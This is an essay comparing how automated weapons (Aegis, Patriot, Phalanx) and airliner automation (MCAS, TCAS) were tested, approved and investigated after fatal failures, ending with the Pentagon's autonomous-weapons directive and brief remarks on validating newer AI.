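Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and the Navy taught people to use very similar technology in opposite ways. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and Army training relied on drills. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify an aircraft, even when automatic rules are switched on. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the IFF equipment might not be working properly. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human. They conclude that neither prevents every accident.

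The training did differ, but teaching Navy crews to trust their own judgement over the equipment did not necessarily make them less likely to fire. The same manual said that if time was short and no correct IFF reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

### Seven minutes near the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The flight to Dubai was 27 minutes late, and its route led almost directly over the ship. The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and a missile hit it about seven minutes later.

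The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles the year before, killing 37 sailors. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. When one of the crew's guns jammed, their ship turned so sharply at 30 knots to keep the other gun on target that books and loose equipment fell from the consoles.

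About three minutes after take-off, a sailor reported an IFF reply in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. Intelligence had linked the reported code to Iranian F-14s, and someone labelled the track "F-14" on the main display. The captain, Will Rogers, told headquarters that he intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. He then waited, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He turned the firing key when it was about ten nautical miles away.

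The ship's computers had recorded the flight second by second. The table compares their data at launch with what the crew told the captain or wrote in the ship's report that day.

| | Recorded by the ship | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
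| Route | In its airway, about three nautical miles from the centre line | Veering into an attack position |

The false F-14 code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. When a sailor selected a track and sent an IFF query, the console accepted replies only from a small area around the track, and the sailor had to move that area by hand to follow the aircraft. The sailor had selected Flight 655 near Bandar Abbas airport and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner had flown on, but the console was still accepting replies from the area around the airport. Unusual air conditions that day could have carried a reply from a parked military aircraft as far as the ship.

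The altitude error is harder to explain. The sailor who coordinated information about the air battle called out a falling altitude over the ship's internal circuit, eventually shouting, although his console would have shown the altitude rising. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of a story unconsciously bends new information to fit it. The investigators also considered simpler explanations, such as that he may have called out the distance, which was falling, and others may have taken it for the altitude. Several sailors remembered seeing 7,800 feet. The aircraft passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

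The crew had the right figures available in the room. Over about three minutes, they radioed warnings to the aircraft, giving its altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on what he had heard. He told investigators that he "had no reason to doubt them".

An officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Sailors on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, also judged it to be a civilian flight, but nobody on the Sides warned the Vincennes. Two of the sailors remembered telling the officer in charge of their ship's tactical decisions, who did not recall hearing it.

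### An altitude missing from the big screen

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed, that stress had probably distorted what the crew perceived, and that nobody had been negligent. He also concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the system's data. Fogarty thought Iran shared the blame for letting an airliner fly into a battle. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, sent the air-threat adviser a letter of censure, but Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn, and no one was disciplined.

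Crist thought the last report, of an aircraft descending rapidly towards the ship, might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single report had been decisive. He pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine nautical miles away could still have attacked, but the same was true of any airliner leaving Bandar Abbas on that route. Crist's view is more convincing because Fogarty described altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile.

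Crowe himself had passed on the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he first told the public that the aircraft had been outside its air corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour.

The design of the displays made the altitude error harder to catch. Four large screens in front of the captain and his senior officers showed each track's position, course and speed, but someone had to look at a small readout on a console to see its altitude as it changed. After trying a mock-up, Crowe wrote that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest, and recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty wanted the Navy to examine how to make the IFF listening area follow the selected aircraft automatically. Carlucci promised changes to the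 displays and psychological testing for operators, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

"Worked as designed" therefore means only that Aegis would have passed verification. The design made it easy to attach one aircraft's code to another and hard for the captain to notice a wrong altitude. This was a failure of validation, because the Navy needed Aegis to help a tired crew tell a fighter from an airliner.

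Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation, and write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft. The inquiry contradicts the second claim. Crowe wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify types of aircraft, and the code it recorded was one that any aircraft could send. The crew also did not consistently distrust the equipment, since they believed the false F-14 code as soon as it appeared on a console. They seem to have accepted whatever supported the idea of an attack, whether it came from a machine or a colleague.

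### Two jets returning to land

The Gettysburg coordinated air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Truman's jets bombed Houthi targets, and the Houthis answered with drones and missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected.

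A ship can recognise a friendly jet in several ways besides its IFF reply. Each aircraft broadcasts its position and identity over Link 16, a military radio network. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into a shared set of tracks. Nearly all of these sources had problems that night or in the weeks before it.

| Source of information | What went wrong |
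|---|---|
| IFF | It failed intermittently, and the sailors on duty did not know |
| Link 16 | It was down for about three hours that evening |
| CEC | It did not match up properly with IFF |
| Radar aircraft overhead | Its radar had problems |
| The ship's own radar | The crew reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed |
| Knowledge of the flight plan | Sailors believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed |

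Most of these details come from passages of the Navy's investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and in Air Force Times. The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group it was defending, and had not helped plan that day's strikes.

Two F/A-18s were coming in to land on the carrier. The Gettysburg's crew first labelled them "unknown" and then took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship fired one missile at each. The two aviators in the leading jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The other jet's pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The crew had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

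Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch for the carrier group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

### Who should have spoken up?

The Navy expects sailors to give "forceful backup", which means telling a superior plainly that something looks wrong and persisting until the superior responds. Investigators found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not give this backup, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that the admiral in command should have stopped the shot at the second jet. That would have been hard, because the two shots came only about a minute apart, but the admiral had far longer to deal with the failing IFF and the lack of joint training.

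Station HYPO's commentary on the case, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, describes how a warning could get lost. One of the Gettysburg's operators recognised a jet from its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the computer system delayed the report. If this account is right, the operator reported the jet in a way the equipment allowed, but the captain needed to be told aloud that the target was American.

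Accounts of the case differ on whether equipment was to blame. The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists too little joint training, too little forceful backup and poor cohesion. It mentions no equipment on the Gettysburg, so a reader could easily conclude that nothing had broken.

The 152-page investigation rules out that conclusion. In the passages TWZ quotes, investigators called Link 16 "noticeably degraded" and listed several kinds of IFF failure. Equipment problems contributed to the shootdown, but investigators still held the captain responsible. They included the condition of IFF, CEC and Link 16 among their reasons for judging the captain's decision wrong, because the captain could have understood the faults and allowed for them.

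The Navy called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). It removed the captain in January 2025. Officials later said the IFF problem affected other ships and that they had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. They also introduced 15 changes to combat training.

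Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology. Army investigators had said much the same about Patriot crews after 2003. The comparison that Kahn and colleagues published a month before the shootdown makes this surprising, because the service taught its crews to doubt IFF, yet this crew assumed it was working. Crews need a display that shows when IFF has failed, even if a manual warns them that it can.

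### The gun that can fire by itself

Phalanx can fire without anyone's approval in its automatic mode. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among weapons that have worked this way under defined conditions for decades.

Automatic mode can still leave the crew some control. When the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on. That gun could search for targets but could not fire until the crew released it.

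In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a missile towards the battleship USS Missouri and the ships around it. The Missouri launched chaff to confuse the missile. A Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode, so no one on board was asked to identify the target. The gun fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri. Nobody died, and a British destroyer shot down the Iraqi missile. The gun had wrongly treated the chaff as a threat, but there was also a human error in leaving it free to fire with a friendly ship in the way.

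The mistake in June 1996 was mostly human. During an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to shoot at. The Yugiri's Phalanx gun hit the aircraft instead, and its two crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's range. The gun could not recognise that the aircraft carried people, so their safety depended on the officer waiting until it was out of range.

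These accidents are a good reason to keep the gun under human control when friendly ships and aircraft are close, but leaving it off can also be deadly. The Stark's Phalanx was not in automatic mode when the Iraqi missiles arrived in 1987. The gun might not have stopped them even in automatic mode, but once the crew understood what was happening, they had no time to switch it on.

### A decision is only as good as its evidence

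Keeping the crew in charge did add some time and restraint. Rogers let the airliner come from 20 nautical miles to about ten before firing, which gave the crew another minute and a half. The Gettysburg did not fire at the third jet. But waiting helps only if someone uses the time to look at different evidence, and during the extra time the Vincennes crew made more reports that the airliner was descending, when it was not.

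Adding more decision-makers did not help either. Rogers asked the regional commander to agree to the attack, and the commander did. But headquarters had no usable live data from the ship, so the commander had to rely on the Vincennes crew's description. Like the second Patriot battery's report in 2003, his agreement was weak confirmation because it rested on the same evidence as the original judgement.

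A fully automatic Aegis might have spared Flight 655, since the system's data were correct, but that depends on the rules Captain Rogers had switched on. The public version of the inquiry leaves out the section on those rules. Aegis would have spared the airliner under a rule to fire only at fast, descending aircraft, but would have destroyed it, possibly sooner than Rogers did, under a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas.

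The overall record cannot show whether the Navy's approach is safer than the Army's. In the Red Sea, one friendly jet was lost in a period with more than 200 attempted attacks, whereas Patriot shot down two friendly jets in 2003 while engaging nine missiles. The Navy's figures look much better, but many of the Red Sea attacks may have involved other weapons or never come near an Aegis ship, and nobody has published how many friendly flights passed within range. The Patriot crews also had more than a thousand coalition flights a day overhead.

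Crowe proposed the most useful remedy in the inquiry's file, a modest requirement that a senior officer confirm or reject any important report, such as a falling altitude, that arrived just as the captain was about to fire. An officer on the Vincennes could have done this by glancing at a console. The Gettysburg's console was itself wrong, so someone there would have had to call the carrier and ask whether it still had jets in the air.

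## Who could refuse, halt or change a system?

In US civil aviation, the FAA approves aircraft that other organisations build and fly, and a separate board investigates crashes. The Department of Defense buys its own weapons, tests them, decides whether they are good enough and usually investigates their accidents. Congress, which controls the money, is the main outside check. Both arrangements have let bad systems through. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. The Army put the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun into production despite poor early tests, but the Secretary of Defense cancelled it before soldiers used it in battle.

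| Power | Civil aviation | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | The FAA, with industry committees | The service that wants the weapon, within Pentagon policy |
| Test independently | The FAA, though manufacturers run most tests | The services' own test agencies, overseen by a Pentagon test office |
| Refuse approval | The FAA | Senior Pentagon officials, or Congress by withholding money |
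| Investigate accidents | The NTSB | Usually the service or command involved |
| Publish findings | The NTSB | The service or command, often with parts removed |
| Order changes | The FAA | The service or the Secretary of Defense |

### Approving, investigating and ordering

The FAA approves an airliner's design, then the factory's production system, and finally each aircraft. It can refuse approval at any stage. If it later finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to inspect, repair or replace specified parts by a deadline. Nobody may legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. The FAA normally publishes a proposal and takes comments first, but in an emergency it can send the order straight to operators.

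Regulators that can order a change don't always do so. Version 7.1 of TCAS corrected the fault behind the Überlingen collision. The European Union ordered airlines to install it by December 2015, but the FAA left the upgrade voluntary for aircraft that already had an older version.

The NTSB can't issue orders, but it can criticise the FAA, as it did after the crashes on Guam and over the Potomac. Congress created the board in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the FAA freely. The manufacturer and the airline help gather evidence because they know the aircraft best, but they take no part in deciding the cause. The FAA must respond to each of the board's recommendations within 90 days, but it can reject them.

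Accidents are rare, so investigators also need reports of mistakes that did no harm. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

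The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was designed to pass on such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the contents. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year. Because reporting is voluntary, these can reveal a problem but not how common it is.

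### How MCAS changed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. When the nose pitched up steeply, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the control column feel lighter as the pilot pulled it back. US rules require the column to get heavier, so that pilots can feel a stall approaching. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail.

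The first design of MCAS activated only in sharp turns at high speed, when the measured angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and force of the turn were both high. It could then tilt the tail by up to 0.6 degrees.

In early 2016 test pilots noticed the same lightness at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. The engineers dropped the second condition because an aircraft can approach a stall at low speed without turning sharply. They also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half of the tail's full nose-down travel, because the tail has less effect at low speed.

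MCAS now depended on one measurement, the angle of attack. The aircraft had two sensors for it, but the software used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly read high, MCAS tilted the tail at 0.27 degrees a second for about nine seconds. The pilot could stop it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

### Major, not catastrophic

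Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", in the hazard classification that determines how much checking software gets. The classification allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one only once in a billion.

Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours (an invented rate). A fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have 12 false readings a year. That rate is acceptable if pilots correct the problem every time. If they sometimes can't, the sensor is up to 10,000 times too unreliable.

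The classification therefore rested on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement and counteract it within a few seconds. Boeing also judged that repeated movements would be no worse than one. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. A false reading also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and makes the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree, so the pilots in Boeing's tests faced an easier problem than the crews who later died.

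There was some evidence against the assumption. A House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and that the pilot had called the result catastrophic.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing had told the FAA mostly about the early version of MCAS. *The Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing submitted still gave the limit as 0.6 degrees. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of the later change to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the flight controls did not. Boeing had presented MCAS as an addition to an existing trim system, which gave those engineers little reason to ask about it.

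In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who decided on training agreed, because they thought the system worked only in extreme manoeuvres at high speed. That November, after flying the simulator, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, but a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

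Delegation made the gap harder to notice. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing's staff, according to the inspector general. In an internal survey that month, 39% of responding Boeing employees with this role reported feeling potential undue pressure. An international panel of regulators concluded in October 2019 that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing was checking it properly. The panel thought FAA staff would probably have demanded a special review if they had known the details.

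The FAA could not realistically abolish delegation. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own designs better than any inspector could. The FAA could reasonably delegate routine checks, such as whether a seat is strong enough, but it couldn't tell which checks on the MAX were routine without knowing what MCAS did.

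### Fifteen more crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The same problem had occurred on the same aircraft the day before, and that crew landed safely after cutting power to the trim motor. Their written report didn't mention that they had cut the power.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on how pilots should respond if the tail moved by itself, but didn't name MCAS in it. In December the agency's analysts estimated that if the software wasn't corrected, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. They assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

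On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people. Its crew cut power to the trim motor, as the directive instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, and they switched the power back on. China grounded the MAX the next day, the European Union the day after that, and the FAA on 13 March.

The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. Under its final directive, MCAS compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the column. Pilots must also train in a simulator. Boeing could have made most of these simple changes in 2016 if it had classified the failure as catastrophic.

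Congress changed the aircraft approval process in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA individually approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and their managers may not interfere with that work. The agency can't delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond.

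The last rule addresses what went wrong with MCAS. The ban on interference is harder to enforce. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the same law reported that some Boeing employees with delegated authority still had reason to fear retaliation. A month earlier, a fuselage panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not fitted its bolts, and the FAA responded by capping Boeing's MAX production.

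The grounding also showed the value of having several authorities that can each refuse approval. Other countries had usually accepted the FAA's judgement of American aircraft. After the crashes, European regulators did their own review and test flights before letting the MAX return to service.

### Sergeant York

In 1983 Congress created a regulator inside the Pentagon, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), because the Pentagon has no equivalent of a foreign regulator. Until then, the services had largely judged their own weapons. The director, a civilian whom the Senate must confirm, reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The office approves the plans for operational tests of major weapons, watches the tests and writes its own assessment. A major weapon can't go into full production until Congress has that assessment.

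One of the office's first cases was the Sergeant York, a computer-aimed gun meant to travel with tanks and protect them from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. Ford Aerospace mounted two 40-millimetre guns and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter on a tank chassis. At a demonstration in 1982, according to the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, the turret swung towards the stand where officers were watching. The Army approved production a few months later.

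In the spring of 1985 the gun defended tanks in mock battles in California and then fired at drones in New Mexico. DOT&E's first director, John Krings, concluded that it had some advantages over the Army's older gun, but did not protect friendly forces adequately and broke down too often. The threat had also changed, as Soviet helicopters were getting missiles with a range of about six kilometres. The gun could reach only about four, so its range would have been too short even if it had met its specification perfectly, which is a failure of validation.

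Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York on 27 August 1985. The government had already spent about $1.8 billion on it, and cancelling it saved roughly another $3 billion. Weinberger based his decision on Krings's report, and Congress had made the decision easier by withholding money until the tests were over.

DOT&E can't cancel a weapon itself, and delaying full production doesn't necessarily stop deliveries. The F-35 fighter didn't get approval for full production until March 2024, largely because the simulator needed for its final tests was years late. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 of the aircraft under what the Pentagon calls low-rate production. By contrast, an airline can't carry passengers in an airliner whose design the FAA hasn't approved.

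### Half the staff

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military officers and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. Hegseth wrote in a memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

DOT&E watches many of the same tests as the services' own test agencies, so the argument about redundancy has some merit. But the office exists to provide that overlap, because a service's testers work for the organisation that wants the weapon, just as Boeing's delegated engineers worked for the company that wanted its aircraft approved. The memo did not specify which functions were redundant, so outsiders can't judge how much useful checking has been lost. The cuts will also save little compared with what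 one honest test report can save. Cancelling the Sergeant York saved as much as the cuts will in ten years, even without adjusting for inflation.

The Pentagon gave efficiency as the reason for the cuts. Some critics suspected another motive, because the cuts came soon after the office had decided to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield. The timing alone doesn't show that they were right.

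### Which weapons need permission?

Before the Pentagon had a separate procedure for autonomous weapons, senior officials decided case by case. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes one they refused, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought it too likely to hit the wrong target. A radio link to an operator would have reduced the risk, but it would have cost more and an enemy could have jammed it.

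By 2009, according to Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, weapon designers were asking how much autonomy the department would allow. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, answered in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive aimed to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but anyone proposing one must go through a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

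The Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires two approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding. Three officials must agree each time. The department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

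An Army drone that flies to a marked area and attacks any missile launcher it finds there is autonomous and needs both approvals, because the operator has chosen a type of target and a place but no particular launcher. If the operator instead picks out one launcher on a screen and the drone homes in on it, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt, provided it has no mode in which it selects the launcher itself.

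| Exempt from senior review | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
| Supervised weapons defending bases or crewed vehicles and ships | Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx in their automatic modes |
| Supervised weapons defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or ships | A gun protecting a robot boat |
| Non-lethal weapons that use no physical force against equipment | A jammer |

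The second and third exemptions cover only weapons aimed at "materiel". The Pentagon's dictionary counts aircraft and ships as materiel, so a crewed aircraft appears to qualify. Patriot and Aegis, which have killed friendly aircrew and airline passengers, therefore fall within an exemption when they defend a base or a ship.

The exemption is defensible, because an incoming missile leaves no time for anything else and the services had decades of experience with both systems. But it depends on what a weapon is for, not on how often it has been wrong, so a Patriot with a poor record in crowded skies needs no more permission than one with a good record.

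The directive excludes mines and cyber weapons, among other things. A Pentagon official told reporters that other policies already governed cyber weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive also leaves a gap around software that recommends targets to people. If a program proposes a hundred targets and an officer approves each one in seconds, the missiles still count as semi-autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the whole chain, from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system.

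### What the directive asks of testers

Weapons exempt from the senior review must still be tested, and the testing must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". A weapon's controls must make clear what the operator has to do and what the weapon will do by itself. After the first operational tests, the service must collect data from use, watch for changes in conditions, and test any new software to make sure it hasn't weakened a safety feature.

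The reviewers must also see proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. This requirement conflicts with the duty to retest, because sending a correction to the troops sooner leaves testers less time to find out what else it changed. At Dhahran in 1991 a correction arrived a day late, but a rushed one could have introduced a new fault.

A weapon that has already passed the review needs another review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This rule would in principle cover a change like the one to MCAS, but somebody has to notice the change and judge it substantial. Nobody with the right authority at Boeing or the FAA did so for MCAS.

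The directive sets no numerical limit on failures. Its standards are "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements, and it states that a weapon doesn't have to achieve the lowest possible risk by never firing. A number would be hard to choose, because the acceptable risk of hitting a friendly aircraft depends on what would happen if the weapon did not fire. But without one, two honest reviewers can disagree about whether a weapon passed on the same test results.

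The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". All the reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon, so their approval isn't independent in the way the FAA's is. But the review does require officials outside the programme to sign the decision.

The 2023 revision changed little of substance. It lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise the reviewers. Breaking Defense reported that experts thought the revision had made a vague process usable without imposing major new limits.

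### Ninety days to rewrite it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025 [Congressional Research Service, 2026].) The deadline was 3 September, but no updated version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

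The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and calls for standard methods of testing them. It gives responsibility for those methods to the intelligence agencies and the Secretary of War, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and doesn't mention DOT&E. An annual review is sensible for a technology that changes this quickly, but ninety days is very short for rewriting rules that went more than a decade before their first major revision.

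Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon whether it had studied the risks properly in the time available, and how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also worried that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident that would end the United States' access to foreign bases.

Congress may set limits of its own. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A law would be harder to change than a directive, which the department can rewrite itself. The House passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version had not reached the floor by mid-September, according to POGO, a group that monitors government spending, although negotiators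 could still work from the committee's text.

Suppliers have tried to refuse too. In early 2026 the Pentagon told AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's response as "unprecedented coercive actions". The June memorandum requires the government to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system, block its use or materially change it without approval.

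Like an aircraft manufacturer, a weapon's maker can't change an approved design on its own authority or stop the customer from using it. The government has a good reason for this, since it would be dangerous to depend on a weapon that its maker could switch off in wartime. But the FAA can ground an unsafe airliner against the airline's wishes, while day to day only the organisation using a weapon can take it out of service.

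### What secrecy protects

Outsiders can't tell how often the senior review has refused a weapon, or whether it has ever approved one. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When the group asked whether that was still true, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports similar answers from officials, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026. The lack of known reviews could mean that the services avoided proposing such weapons, that all of them fell under an exemption, or that the reviews took place in secret.

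The military has a strong case for keeping a system's performance secret. If an enemy learned that a ship's computer labels aircraft hostile above 500 knots, its pilots would fly at 490. Test reports describe the conditions in which a weapon fails, which is what an attacker most wants to know. NORAD kept the poor results of Sky Shield secret for decades, and even the FAA classified the detection rates that baggage scanners had to reach under its 1993 standard. Airliners don't have this problem, because a published fault in a trim system is harder to exploit than a gap in a radar's coverage.

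Another reason to keep accident testimony confidential is that, as with NASA's reporting system, people admit more when they aren't risking their careers. The US Air Force usually runs two inquiries after a serious crash. A safety board promises some witnesses that nobody will use their testimony to punish them, and keeps it private. A second board collects its own evidence and publishes a report.

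Neither argument covers everything the Pentagon withholds. If it disclosed that the senior review had considered, say, six weapons and refused two, an enemy would gain very little, but Congress would learn whether the review ever rejects a weapon. The Pentagon could publish such totals each year and give the details to lawmakers and auditors with security clearances.

With its 2021 report, DOT&E began putting some test results that were sensitive but not classified into a separate edition that the public can't see. Members of Congress can still read that edition, but they have small staffs and hundreds of weapons to follow. In the past, they often learned what to ask from journalists and outside engineers who had read the public version.

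## Which of these methods carry over to newer AI?

The methods that made collision alarms safe would work fairly well for an automated weapon that shoots down drones, but they cover only part of what a language model does when it advises a military staff. A collision alarm does one task, its failures are easy to count, and engineers had decades to correct it. People can ask a general-purpose model almost anything, and its maker may replace it within months. Even so, the head of one AI company wants the government to regulate the most capable models much as the FAA regulates aircraft.

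### The case for borrowing from aviation

Katz and colleagues offer collision alarms as a case study for other high-stakes systems, many of which also have uncertain sensor readings, unpredictable people around them and failures too rare to observe directly. Researchers first used adaptive stress testing, an automated search for likely failures, on collision alarms and have since applied it to self-driving cars and language models.

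Katz and colleagues also describe validation as a cycle that continues after approval. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an instruction to climb or descend, it broadcasts a record of that instruction. A monitoring programme collects these records along with the tracks of nearby aircraft, so engineers can find bad instructions without waiting for a pilot to complain.

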